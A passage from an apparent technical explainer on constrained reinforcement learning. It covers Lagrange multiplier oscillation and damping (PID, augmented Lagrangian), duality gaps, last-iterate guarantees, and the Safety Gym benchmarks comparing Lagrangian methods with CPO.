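The optimal policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability in every region, so the agent spends a third of its time in each. This meets both requirements exactly, and no policy that meets them can spend more than a third of its time in R₀.

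In the weighted version, a step in R₀ scores 1, a step in R₁ scores λ₁ and a step in R₂ scores λ₂. The outcome depends on the weights:

- If both are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ at every second step. That leaves half of its time for two regions that together need two thirds.
- If either is above 1, the agent settles in the region with the larger weight and never goes back to R₀.
- If both equal 1, every step scores the same wherever the agent is, and all policies tie.

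The duality gap is zero here too, since at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 the Lagrangian is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, the optimal share of time in R₀. But these weights don't help a learner choose a policy, because all policies tie under them, and finding the optimum among the tied policies means solving the original problem.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constrained learning can solve problems that no weighted sum of rewards can. Their example does not rule out every other single score. For example, an entropy bonus would favour equal probabilities in every region, which is the optimal policy when each region needs a third of the time.

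### Updating the multiplier during execution

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a remedy that gives up the search for a single optimal policy. They treat λ as part of the state and keep changing it after training ends.

During training, the algorithm draws many combinations of state and multiplier λ and scores each action by the weighted reward for that λ. Any standard reinforcement learning method can then train a single policy π(a|s,λ) that maximizes the weighted reward for every λ. At this stage, the algorithm does not adjust λ in response to the constraint.

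Execution starts with λ = 0. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps using the policy for the current λ, measures its average cost over those steps, and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (average cost − d))

The agent then continues with the policy for the new λ. The step size η sets how strongly λ responds. The network's parameters no longer change, so the agent only switches between policies it has already learned.

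With η = 0.08 and an update after every trip, a fast trip raises the courier's λ by 0.24 and a slow trip lowers it by 0.08. Starting from 0, λ reaches 1.20 after five fast trips. Three slow trips then lower it to 0.96, and one fast trip returns it to 1.20. This four-trip cycle repeats forever. The multiplier serves as the counter that the courier needs to go fast on every fourth trip without randomness. As long as λ is never cut off at zero, λ/η is the total cost so far minus the total budget for those trips.

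Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the long-run average of such a run meets every constraint. They also prove that its expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest amount by which a single step can deviate from a requirement. The proof assumes a strictly feasible policy, bounded signals, and stretches of execution long enough to give unbiased estimates of each policy's averages. For the courier, B is 3 and the bound allows a loss of up to 0.36, although the repeating cycle earns the full 7.

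The theorem does not cover the individual policies used along the way. The courier is always following either "always fast" or "always slow", so stopping at some λ and deploying the policy for that value does not give a solution. The guarantee also holds only in the long run. After its first five trips, the courier is 15 units of cost over budget. It never makes up this excess, which becomes negligible only when averaged over a growing number of trips. A smaller η tightens the bound on reward but lengthens this opening phase.

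Averaging all the policies from such a run also recovers the optimum, but with neural networks this generally requires storing every set of parameters. Lu and colleagues point out that a single policy drawn from the collection meets the constraint only on average over the draw. If each courier were assigned a policy this way, a quarter of them would take the fast route on every trip.

In their main experiment, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues placed an agent in a 10-by-10 square with four regions, where it had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The task had no main reward to maximise, so the result supports the claim about constraints but doesn't test the claim about near-optimal reward.

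The method suits systems that run continuously, can measure their own costs and can tolerate briefly exceeding their limits. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) applies it to a simulated electricity grid in which up to 1,000 agents share a limit on average consumption. Each agent keeps its own copy of λ and adjusts it to agree with its neighbours' copies. The agents met both the limit and their demand, with costs within 0.2% of those under a central controller. When they did not exchange λ with their neighbours, they stayed within the limit only by postponing their demand indefinitely.

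### Limited policies and independent agents

The duality theorem holds when the learner can use any randomised policy, which real learners cannot do. If a courier can choose only between "always fast" and "always slow", its best feasible policy earns 6, but its dual value, the minimum over λ of the larger of 10 − 3λ and 6 + λ, is still 7. The duality gap is now 1, and no multiplier can close it.

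Paternain and colleagues give a bound for neural networks and other restricted policy classes. If the class can imitate any policy to within ε, where ε is the largest total difference in action probabilities in any state, the dual value falls short of the unrestricted optimum by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). The constant grows with the size of the signals and with the multiplier for a slightly stricter constraint. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100.

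This describes the dual value, not the policy that training produces. Without randomisation, the courier has a dual value of 7, equal to the unrestricted optimum, but it cannot earn more than 6 within its budget.

Paternain and colleagues tested the effect on a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap practically vanished when they solved for the best reply exactly. It grew as they made the agent treat larger blocks of the grid as a single state, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn the task.

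They also concede that most policy networks in use do not meet their condition. A network for continuous control typically outputs the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes the variance. If that distribution is Gaussian, it has only one peak, so it cannot concentrate probability on two very different actions, as an optimal policy under a budget may need to.

Agents that act independently can face a similar restriction. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that such problems can have a positive gap even without limits on each agent's own policy. Mixing two joint plans may require the agents to share a random draw, which they cannot do if each randomises separately. The electricity grid does not have this problem because no agent's actions affect another's state, and rewards and consumption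 add up across agents.

### Uncertain dynamics

Duality can also fail when the designer does not know exactly how the environment behaves. In the robust version of the problem, the transition probabilities may take any value in a given range, and both the reward and the constraint are evaluated at their worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example with a positive duality gap.

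The agent starts at home, where each step earns a reward of 1. It can stay or try to leave. An attempt fails with probability p, which may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. If the attempt succeeds, the agent spends one step outside, which earns no reward but counts 1 towards a requirement, and then returns home. The worst case is p = 0.25 for the reward, when the agent leaves home most often, and p = 0.75 for the requirement.

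Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap between the best constrained reward and the dual value with a required total of 1, but at their discount factor of 0.5 no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. With a requirement of 0.1, their formulas give a best constrained reward of about 1.727 and a dual value of about 1.755, a gap of about 0.027, or 1.6% of the reward.

The averaging step in the proof of zero duality gap explains this difference. Choosing between two fixed plans at the start of each episode, "always try to leave" with probability 0.45 and "always stay" otherwise, meets the requirement and guarantees 1.755. In an ordinary CMDP, a policy that draws a new action at each step could match the occupancy measure of this mixture. Here, the policy needed to match it depends on p. The agent would have to try to leave on 37% of its steps at home if p is 0.25, and on 42% if p is 0.75. A single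 policy has to use 42% to be sure of meeting the requirement, so it loses reward if p is 0.25.

The example shows that a gap can exist, but not how large it usually is. Ma and colleagues add that multiplier methods may still reach the best policy when the gap is positive. In 2024, Zhang, Panaganti and co-workers proved that the gap disappears if the learner may randomly draw a deterministic policy at the start of each episode. Ma and colleagues regard this as a redefinition of the problem, since the learner in the classical version randomises its action in each state.

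## Why the Lagrange multiplier oscillates and how it is damped

Solving the dual problem exactly would mean training a policy to completion for every value of λ. With neural networks this costs too much, so the usual algorithm adjusts the policy and the multiplier in turn and waits for neither to settle. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Average the cost over those episodes to estimate J_C(π).
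3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(estimated cost − d)).
4. Move the policy's parameters a little in the direction that raises reward minus λ times cost.

The learning rate η sets how far λ moves for each unit of excess cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as the learned price of violating the constraint. For step 4, most researchers use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a training algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update.

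The SafePO software library's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* gives an example with a budget of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and a measured cost of 50. One update under the plain rule would raise λ from 0.001 to 0.876. The library's code then divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't also produce a large policy step. At λ = 9, for example, cost has nine tenths of the weight and reward has one tenth. The division changes the size of the step but not which policy is best for a given λ.

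### Why the multiplier lags behind the cost

The multiplier λ adds up past excesses, so it depends more on the history of the cost than on its present level. This sum is still small when the cost first rises above the budget, and it is largest when the cost has come back down to the budget. The learner therefore keeps reducing the cost even though it already meets the budget.

The courier robot shows this in its simplest form. Let θ = 4p be its average cost, where p is again the share of fast trips. Its average reward is 6 + θ, so the Lagrangian is 6 + θ − λ(θ − d), with d = 1. If the learner adjusts θ and λ continuously, each along its own gradient, they follow:

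dθ/dt = 1 − λ

dλ/dt = θ − d

The solution is θ = 1 and λ = 1. Suppose training starts with the multiplier at its correct value, but the courier takes the fast route on half its trips.

| Point in the cycle | Average cost θ | Multiplier λ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | Cost is over budget, so λ rises |
| One quarter | 1 | 2 | Cost is on budget, but λ is at its peak, so cost keeps falling |
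| Halfway | 0 | 1 | Cost is under budget, so λ falls |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0 | Cost is on budget, but λ is at its lowest, so cost keeps rising |

After another quarter cycle, θ and λ return to their starting values, and the cycle repeats forever. Their squared distance from the solution, (θ − d)² + (λ − 1)², changes at the rate 2(θ − d)(1 − λ) + 2(λ − 1)(θ − d), which is zero. The pair therefore circles the solution at a constant distance, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

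In practice the updates are discrete, which can make the oscillation grow. If both updates use the old values and have step size h, each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + h². At h = 0.1, one cycle takes about 63 steps and ends 37% farther from the solution than it began. The constraint λ ≥ 0 eventually stops the growth, but the oscillation continues. Updating λ first and using its new value in the policy step, as in the list above, prevents the growth but not the oscillation.

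The robot that chooses a speed v, from the discussion of penalty weights, does not oscillate. Its reward is 4v − v² and its cost is v, so dv/dt = 4 − 2v − λ. The term −2v acts like friction, and v and λ settle at 1 and 2. Platt and Barr showed in the 1980s that, in general, the curvature of the objective and the constraint supplies the damping, and that the system converges if there is enough of it. The courier's trade-off is linear, so it has no curvature to supply damping.

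### Fast and slow multipliers

If the multiplier has learning rate η, the courier's cycle takes time 2π/√η. A run that starts on budget with λ = 0 overshoots the budget by 1/√η. Cutting η from 1 to 1/4 doubles both the overshoot and the length of the cycle, so a slower multiplier leads to larger and longer violations.

Convergence proofs nevertheless require the multiplier to change slowly. In Borkar's 2005 analysis, which Spoor and colleagues summarise, the policy and its value estimates change on a fast time scale and λ on a slow one. The policy therefore stays close to optimal for the current λ, and λ moves steadily down the convex dual function D(λ). This is a long-run result, and the learner may first go through many policies that break the constraint while the penalty builds up.

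Separating the time scales doesn't give the courier a usable policy either. The courier's best response to λ jumps from "always fast" to "always slow" at λ = 1. A slowly updated multiplier ends up close to 1, but a policy that reacts fully to each small change in λ keeps switching between the two routes.

### Proportional and derivative control

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated the oscillation as a control engineering problem. A controller adjusts an input, such as the power of a heater, to hold a measured quantity at a target. Here it adjusts λ to hold the cost at the budget. The usual update responds to the accumulated difference between cost and budget, which engineers call integral control. In one of their training runs, a simulated four-legged robot had a cost budget of 200, and the cost and the multiplier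 oscillated throughout, a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

Their remedy is the standard one in engineering, the PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

- Δ is the current excess, cost − d.
- I is the running sum of the excesses, with a floor at zero.
- ∂ is the increase in cost since the earlier measurement, or zero if the cost fell.

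The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. With K_P = K_D = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary multiplier, and K_I takes the place of η.

The proportional term makes λ respond at once to a violation and drop again as soon as the cost does. In the courier's equations, it adds β dθ/dt to the rate at which λ changes. Writing u for the excess θ − d, the two equations then combine into:

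d²u/dt² + β du/dt + u = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction β. Without friction, the weight oscillates forever. At β = 1, each full swing is about 3% as large as the one before, and at β = 2 the oscillation disappears.

Proportional control alone can't hold the courier's cost at the budget. At the solution, the excess is zero and so is the proportional term, but the courier needs λ = 1 to stay there. With K_P alone, its cost would settle 1/K_P above the budget, as it does under a squared penalty on the excess. The integral term keeps λ at 1 once the excess is gone.

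The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the budget. Stooke and colleagues applied it only when the cost was rising, so that it never slows a return to safety. The difference between two noisy cost estimates is noisier than either estimate, so they smoothed this term and compared costs 15 rounds apart.

"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" analyzes a simplified problem mathematically, in which the constraint must hold with equality and training runs in continuous time. The paper left a rigorous treatment of the proportional and derivative terms to later work, so its case for PID control in deep reinforcement learning rested on experiments.

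### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and tested it in OpenAI's Safety Gym. With the ordinary multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot and were slow to settle in most of the environments.

They examined the learning rate most closely in DoggoGoal2, where a robot with 12 joints has to reach goals within a cost budget of 50. With integral control alone, raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they vanished, which is consistent with the courier's equations. But high values of K_I lowered the reward. To find out why, they compared K_I = 0.001 with K_I = 0.1 in a related task, DoggoButton1. At the higher value, the weight on cost swung between its extremes from one round to the next, and the policy spent much of its training either only reducing cost or only increasing reward.

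Proportional control removed the need to choose between the two problems. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations in DoggoGoal2 shrank to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to K_I = 0.1, so the usable settings spanned a thousandfold range. Stooke and colleagues also added up the excess cost over all of training. For the same total excess, proportional-integral control reached higher returns than the ordinary multiplier did at any learning rate they tried. Adding proportional control reduced the total excess in all four environments they studied this way, as long as K_I was below 0.1. The robots in these environments ranged from a simple point to the 12-jointed walker. At higher K_I, the fast integral term dominated.

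The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in DoggoButton1. In two other tasks, Stooke and colleagues raised the budget partway through training, from 10 to 35 and from 50 to 100. Derivative control made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit, which would give an operator more time to decide whether to stop a real system.

These experiments are good evidence that a proportional term damps the multiplier's oscillations, because the effect appeared over a wide range of settings. The size of the effect is less certain, because each point in the sweeps averages only four runs and Stooke and colleagues tuned the controllers by hand.

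### Starting values and the scale of the reward

Since the right multiplier scales with the reward, a designer who doubles the rewards must also double the multiplier's starting value and all three controller constants to keep the same training behaviour. The balance between reward and cost can also shift within a single run as the policy improves.

Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient at each round, multiplying it by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. At λ = 1, reward and cost then have equal weight in the policy update, whatever their units. When they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, the training curves differed dramatically without the rescaling and were nearly identical with it. The drawback is that λ alone no longer gives the exchange rate between reward and cost, since the ratio changes during training.

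The rescaling also suggests a starting value of 1, a choice on which theory had offered little guidance. Stooke and colleagues themselves started at 0, SafePO's example starts at 0.001, and Spoor and colleagues used the rescaling and started at 1. The earlier warning was about high starting values, but a low starting value or learning rate can lead to violations, according to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another software library.

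*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes agents whose multiplier changes from episode to episode at deployment. Each environment has its own multiplier ceiling and step size. The ceiling is 1 in the DarkRoom task and 30 in the PointGoal and Ant tasks. On average, the multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of its ceiling and then declined slowly.

### Later comparisons of the controllers

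Independent tests have been less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. On a driving task, both multipliers had the same average reward during training. The PID version had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but in the worst 1% of episodes its cost was at least 83, against at least 64 for the ordinary multiplier.

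The largest comparison, by Spoor and colleagues, used 2,480 training runs, with ten repetitions per setting. The ordinary multiplier ended training with an average cost within budget in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and budget, and proportional-integral control did so in 9. Among the methods that met the budget, they rated the ordinary multiplier best in seven cases, proportional-integral control in six and a fixed weight in two. No method met the budget in the remaining case.

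These averages hide large differences between runs. On one task with a budget of 25, proportional-integral control had an average cost of 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3, so some runs must have been well over the budget. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter budget than they need.

The study by Spoor and colleagues is a weak test of damping, however, because it used only one controller setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 with no derivative term. In the courier's equations, an integral constant of 0.0001 would need a proportional constant of 0.02 to stop the oscillation, 200 times the value they used. This is only a rough guide because neural networks have different scales, but Stooke and colleagues had also obtained their results with a K_P much larger than K_I. The ordinary multiplier's nominal learning rate was 0.035, 350 times the controller's K_I, so the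 two rules differed in speed as well as in damping. Spoor and colleagues describe their setting as the most common in practice and acknowledge that a wider search would be more informative. Their results show that a common controller configuration brings no reliable gain, but they don't show how well a carefully tuned one would do.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID multipliers still oscillate and lag. They instead use active disturbance rejection control, a more elaborate technique from control engineering that estimates outside influences on a system and compensates for them. They report up to 74% fewer violations and average costs up to 67% lower. The cost figure is hard to interpret because a policy gains nothing from reducing its cost further once it is within budget.

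### The same damping from a squared penalty

Optimisation theory has had its own remedy for oscillation since 1969. The augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. If the cost has to equal the budget exactly, it is:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) − (β/2)(J_C(π) − d)²

When the learner follows the gradient of this expression, the total weight on cost is λ + β(J_C(π) − d). Here λ is the accumulated excess and the β term is proportional to the current excess, as in a proportional-integral controller. For the courier, the policy equation becomes dθ/dt = 1 − λ − β(θ − d), while λ follows its original rule. Combining the two gives the same spring equation as before, with the same friction β.

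Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that this holds beyond the courier example. For equality constraints, the two methods produce exactly the same sequence of parameters if their coefficients are equal and their starting points correspond. The proof also covers Adam, the optimiser that most deep-learning programs use.

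The two methods match less closely for a cost budget, because it is an inequality constraint. The multiplier can't go below zero, and the methods apply this floor at different points, so their paths can diverge. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien proved that they still share the same stable end points, provided the multiplier isn't zero where the budget is exactly met. If both methods start close enough to such a point, one converges to it if and only if the other does. The result doesn't guarantee that training from an arbitrary start will reach a solution.

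The equivalence also explains why damping helped in the cosine–sine example. At the solution for a limit of 0.5, the weighted sum curves downward, with a second derivative of about −1.15, and the squared penalty adds 0.75β. When β exceeds about 1.54, the total curves upward and the solution becomes a minimum. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show more generally that a strong enough proportional term makes every well-behaved local solution stable and removes oscillation near it. But too strong a term makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning much steeper in some directions than in others, which can slow convergence. The right strength depends on the unknown solution, so designers still have to tune it, but they can borrow established schedules for raising the penalty from augmented Lagrangian methods.

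The equivalence holds only if the learner takes a single policy step for each multiplier update. If it takes several, only the first corresponds to a step on the augmented Lagrangian. The rest use a fixed multiplier, so they follow the ordinary Lagrangian, which lacks the extra curvature. PPO normally takes many small steps on each batch of episodes, and Stooke and colleagues updated λ only once per batch. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to their results, though it makes them less surprising. For such cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend adding the squared penalty to the objective explicitly.

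### The average policy and the final policy

Many proofs for multiplier methods concern the average iterate, which is the mixture of all policies held during training. The courier's cycle shows that such proofs may guarantee little about the last iterate, the policy held at the end. Over a full circle, the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 7, which is the constrained optimum. But the cost and the multiplier are never both right at the same time, and the final policy depends on when training stops. It may have a cost of 2, twice the budget, or a cost of 0 and a reward of only 6.

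To use the guarantee, designers would have to store every policy and draw one at random, which has the drawbacks described earlier. In the courier's cycle, half of the policies exceed the budget. Averaging the networks' parameters does not solve this, because the resulting network may not behave like a random draw from the stored policies. In practice, designers deploy the final policy, which the proof does not cover.

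The entropy bonus described earlier is one way to obtain a guarantee for the final policy. The squared penalty is another, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. Their algorithm holds λ fixed while it trains a policy on the augmented Lagrangian to a set accuracy, then updates λ and repeats with a stricter accuracy. For a cost budget, the total weight on cost during training is max(0, λ + β(J_C(π) − d)).

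This weight breaks the courier's tie. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the weight reaches 1 when the average cost is 2, so the best policy takes the fast route on half of its trips. The algorithm then raises λ by half of β times the excess, to 0.5. The next policy has an average cost of 1.5 and the one after that 1.25, and the policies approach the optimum without overshooting it. Each policy along the way is a single randomised policy that the designer could deploy.

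Like the proof of the duality theorem, this proof relies on occupancy measures. The augmented Lagrangian is concave in them, so standard results for concave problems apply. The remaining difficulty is that the usual analysis of policy training assumes a fixed reward. Here the weight on cost depends on the policy's average cost, so the effective reward changes whenever the policy does.

To bring both the loss of reward and the constraint violation below ε, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² multiplier updates and 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations in total. Halving ε multiplies the bound on computation by 64. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier algorithms with last-iterate guarantees have much better rates. One published by Ying and co-workers in 2022 needs on the order of 1/ε² evaluations, and one published by Gladin and co-workers in 2023 needs only on the order of log(1/ε), but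 both results cover only problems small enough to list every state and action in a table. The augmented Lagrangian method extends to a simple class of parametrised policies at the same 1/ε⁶ rate, if the class can represent the required policies closely enough. The proofs also assume that an episode could start in any state, and they don't cover neural networks.

Lu and colleagues tested their method with neural networks on three tasks in which a simulated robot has to run fast without breaking a speed limit too often, with a cost budget of 25. They combined the method with PPO and with SPMA, a newer training algorithm, and compared both combinations with PPO using an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The figures in brackets are the final policy's average cost relative to the budget.

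| Task | Ordinary multiplier, PPO | Augmented Lagrangian, PPO | Augmented Lagrangian, SPMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,224 (−5.0) | 3,043 (+2.4) | 3,202 (−2.7) |
| HalfCheetah | 3,010 (−7.7) | 2,934 (−7.1) | 2,933 (−0.7) |
| Hopper | 1,675 (−6.6) | 1,644 (−9.9) | 1,687 (−6.1) |

The SPMA version oscillated least and stayed closest to the budget, but the ordinary multiplier met the budget on all three tasks and earned the highest return on two. On Ant, the ordinary multiplier's worst recorded result was 2.3 below the budget, while SPMA's was 7.2 above it. On Hopper the order was reversed, with the ordinary multiplier 7.7 above the budget at worst and SPMA 2.7 below.

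For each method, Lu and colleagues used a grid search to choose the settings with the highest return among those that roughly met the budget. Such a search can find settings at which an ordinary multiplier happens to end at a good value. It also requires many training runs, which are practical in a simulator but seldom on a physical robot.

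## Safety during training and the Safety Gym benchmarks

When a physical robot learns by trial and error, constraint violations during training have real consequences, just as they do afterwards. The definition of a CMDP limits only the average cost of the policy that solves the problem, and places no condition on the policies the learner tries along the way.

Suppose two courier robots each make 1,000 training trips and end with the optimal policy, which takes the fast route on a quarter of trips. One robot took the fast route on its first 400 trips, at a total cost of 1,600, while the other took the slow route on its first 400, at no cost. Both solved the CMDP equally well, but only the second robot explored safely.

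Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP framework alone provides no way to achieve or measure safe exploration. Some earlier researchers compared learning curves by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller cost spikes. Others counted how often the learner entered an undesirable state. Ray and colleagues favour counting across everything the learner did, not just its behaviour in separate test episodes.

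How much this matters depends on where training takes place, since a collision in a simulator harms nobody. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to prove inadequate for problems such as interaction with people, and expected training to move into the real world. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) instead assume in *SB-TRPO* that training happens in a simulator or another contained setting, and aim only for a safe final policy.

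Most learners also can't avoid violations entirely. Ray and colleagues point out that a learner with no model of its environment and no stored experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

### The Safety Gym tasks

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in November 2019 to measure progress on safe exploration. In each task, a simulated robot moves around a cluttered area. There are three robots:

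- Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving.
- Car has two wheels that it drives independently.
- Doggo has four legs and 12 controls, so it has to learn to walk as well as to navigate.

Each robot can attempt three tasks: reaching a series of positions (Goal), pressing whichever button is highlighted (Button), and pushing a box to a target (Push). The things to avoid include marked danger areas on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons.

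Every combination of robot and task has an easy version without hazards, a level 1 version with some and a level 2 version with many. This makes 18 constrained environments and nine unconstrained ones. The layout changes at random before each episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

The cost is 1 for every step with an unsafe interaction and 0 for every other step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The software sets no cost budget. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues used a budget of 25, which allows a robot to be unsafe on 2.5% of its steps.

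They recommend three measures:

- the average return of the final policy
- the average cost per episode of the final policy
- the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps

If the average training episode exactly meets the budget, the cost rate is 0.025. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run at this rate contains 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, so its run contains 2.5 million. A run can therefore count as safe throughout training with far more violations than anyone would accept from a physical robot near people.

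The cost rate includes all costs, even those within the budget, because Ray and colleagues reason that equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of harm. They concede that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. They rank any policy that meets the budget above any policy that exceeds it. Among policies that meet it, one dominates another if it is better on either return or cost rate and no worse on the other measure.

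### Lagrangian methods against CPO

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. PPO and its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), ignore the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The fifth is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and Held published with two co-authors in 2017.

The table averages end-of-training results over all 18 constrained environments, with three runs in each. All figures are relative to PPO. Violation is how far the average cost exceeds the budget, so 0.5 would mean half of PPO's excess.

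| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the budget but lost two thirds or more of the return. Their small remaining violations may be noise, since costs below the budget don't offset costs above it in this measure. CPO kept most of the return, but its violation was 59% as large as that of PPO, which had no constraint. CPO also had a higher cost rate than the Lagrangian methods, although it was designed to keep every policy during training close to the budget.

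OpenAI called the strength of the Lagrangian methods surprising and said it overturned a previous result. With only three runs per environment, the difference between the two Lagrangian methods could be chance. The difference in constraint violation between them and CPO is much larger, and CPO did worse on every group of environments that Ray and colleagues reported.

The Lagrangian methods also did badly on the harder tasks, which the averages do not show. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 51% of unconstrained PPO's return at level 1 and 15% at level 2. It earned 57% with Point but only 5% with Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing with Doggo, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk and complete the tasks. The two Lagrangian methods kept Doggo's cost near the budget mostly because they made little progress on the tasks. CPO kept 55% of PPO's return with Doggo but exceeded the budget by slightly more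 than PPO did.

### CPO's trust-region step

CPO does not carry a multiplier over from one round to the next. In each round, it uses data from the current policy to solve a small constrained problem:

maximise the predicted reward of the new policy

subject to: predicted cost ≤ d, and average KL divergence from the current policy ≤ δ

The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities of two policies differ. The limit δ on this divergence defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one that predictions from the current policy's data should be reliable. TRPO uses the same region without the cost condition.

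The predictions assume that the new policy will visit the same states as the current one, which is only roughly true. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. If some policy in the trust region meets the predicted budget, the new policy satisfies:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

The value of ε is the largest change in expected later cost, up or down, that can result in any state from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy takes over.

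The bound is weak for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 1,400ε. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted total is at most 100, so at ε = 0.1 the extra term of 140 already exceeds the largest possible total. CPO can stay near the budget in practice only if its predictions are much better than the worst case.

The working algorithm adds further approximations. It treats reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters and estimates their gradients from a batch of episodes. If the resulting step fails the estimated constraints, the algorithm shortens it. If no step in the trust region can meet the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces the cost and ignores the reward.

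In the 2017 experiments, robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit, while with a learned multiplier the cost often ended up above or below it. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with a learned multiplier roughly met its constraint until about round 350. It then learned to run, and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

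In Safety Gym, CPO exceeded the budget in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones, but they ran no experiment to isolate the cause. The random layouts make the cost harder to estimate. A batch for Point or Car contains only 30 episodes. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 30, the estimated average has a standard error of about 5.5, which is more than a fifth of the budget.

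Ray and colleagues also left out the original algorithm's learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. The 2017 version could add this estimate to the cost as a safety margin. This omission is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CPO nearly met its constraints in 2017 even without the margin.

CPO probably exceeds the budget partly because it carries nothing over from earlier rounds. If its predictions regularly underestimate the cost, the same excess can recur in every round. An ordinary multiplier keeps rising for as long as the cost exceeds the budget, whatever the reason. This accumulation lets it correct a persistent error, though it also makes the multiplier oscillate.

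Wagner and colleagues show that CPO's recovery step can permanently limit a learner's reward even when every calculation is exact. In their example, the cost budget is zero, and the learner earns a reward by moving to a second state, where one action is safe and the other may incur a cost. The best policy is to move there and take the safe action. A learner that starts with a mixture of actions is over budget, so CPO takes recovery steps. As long as the learner sometimes takes the risky action, moving to the second state more often would raise the cost, so CPO never increases the probability of moving. A learner that starts by moving in 20% of episodes can therefore never earn more than 20% of the available reward.

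One method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, an exact version of this update has been proven to converge to the highest reward available at the lowest achievable cost.

Achiam (2021), one of Safety Gym's designers, recounts in the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the benchmark revealed the limits of CPO and prompted the work on PID multipliers.

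### Safety-Gymnasium and its wider set of tasks

Safety Gym depended on a software package that lost support after 2021. In 2023, researchers in Beijing released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which runs on current software and adds two robots, a four-legged "ant" and a racing car. It also includes tasks with several agents, tasks in which the robot receives only camera images, and tasks in which a pair of robotic hands throws and catches a ball.

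The most widely used addition is a set of velocity tasks, in which a simulated body earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. These tasks have no obstacles or random layouts.

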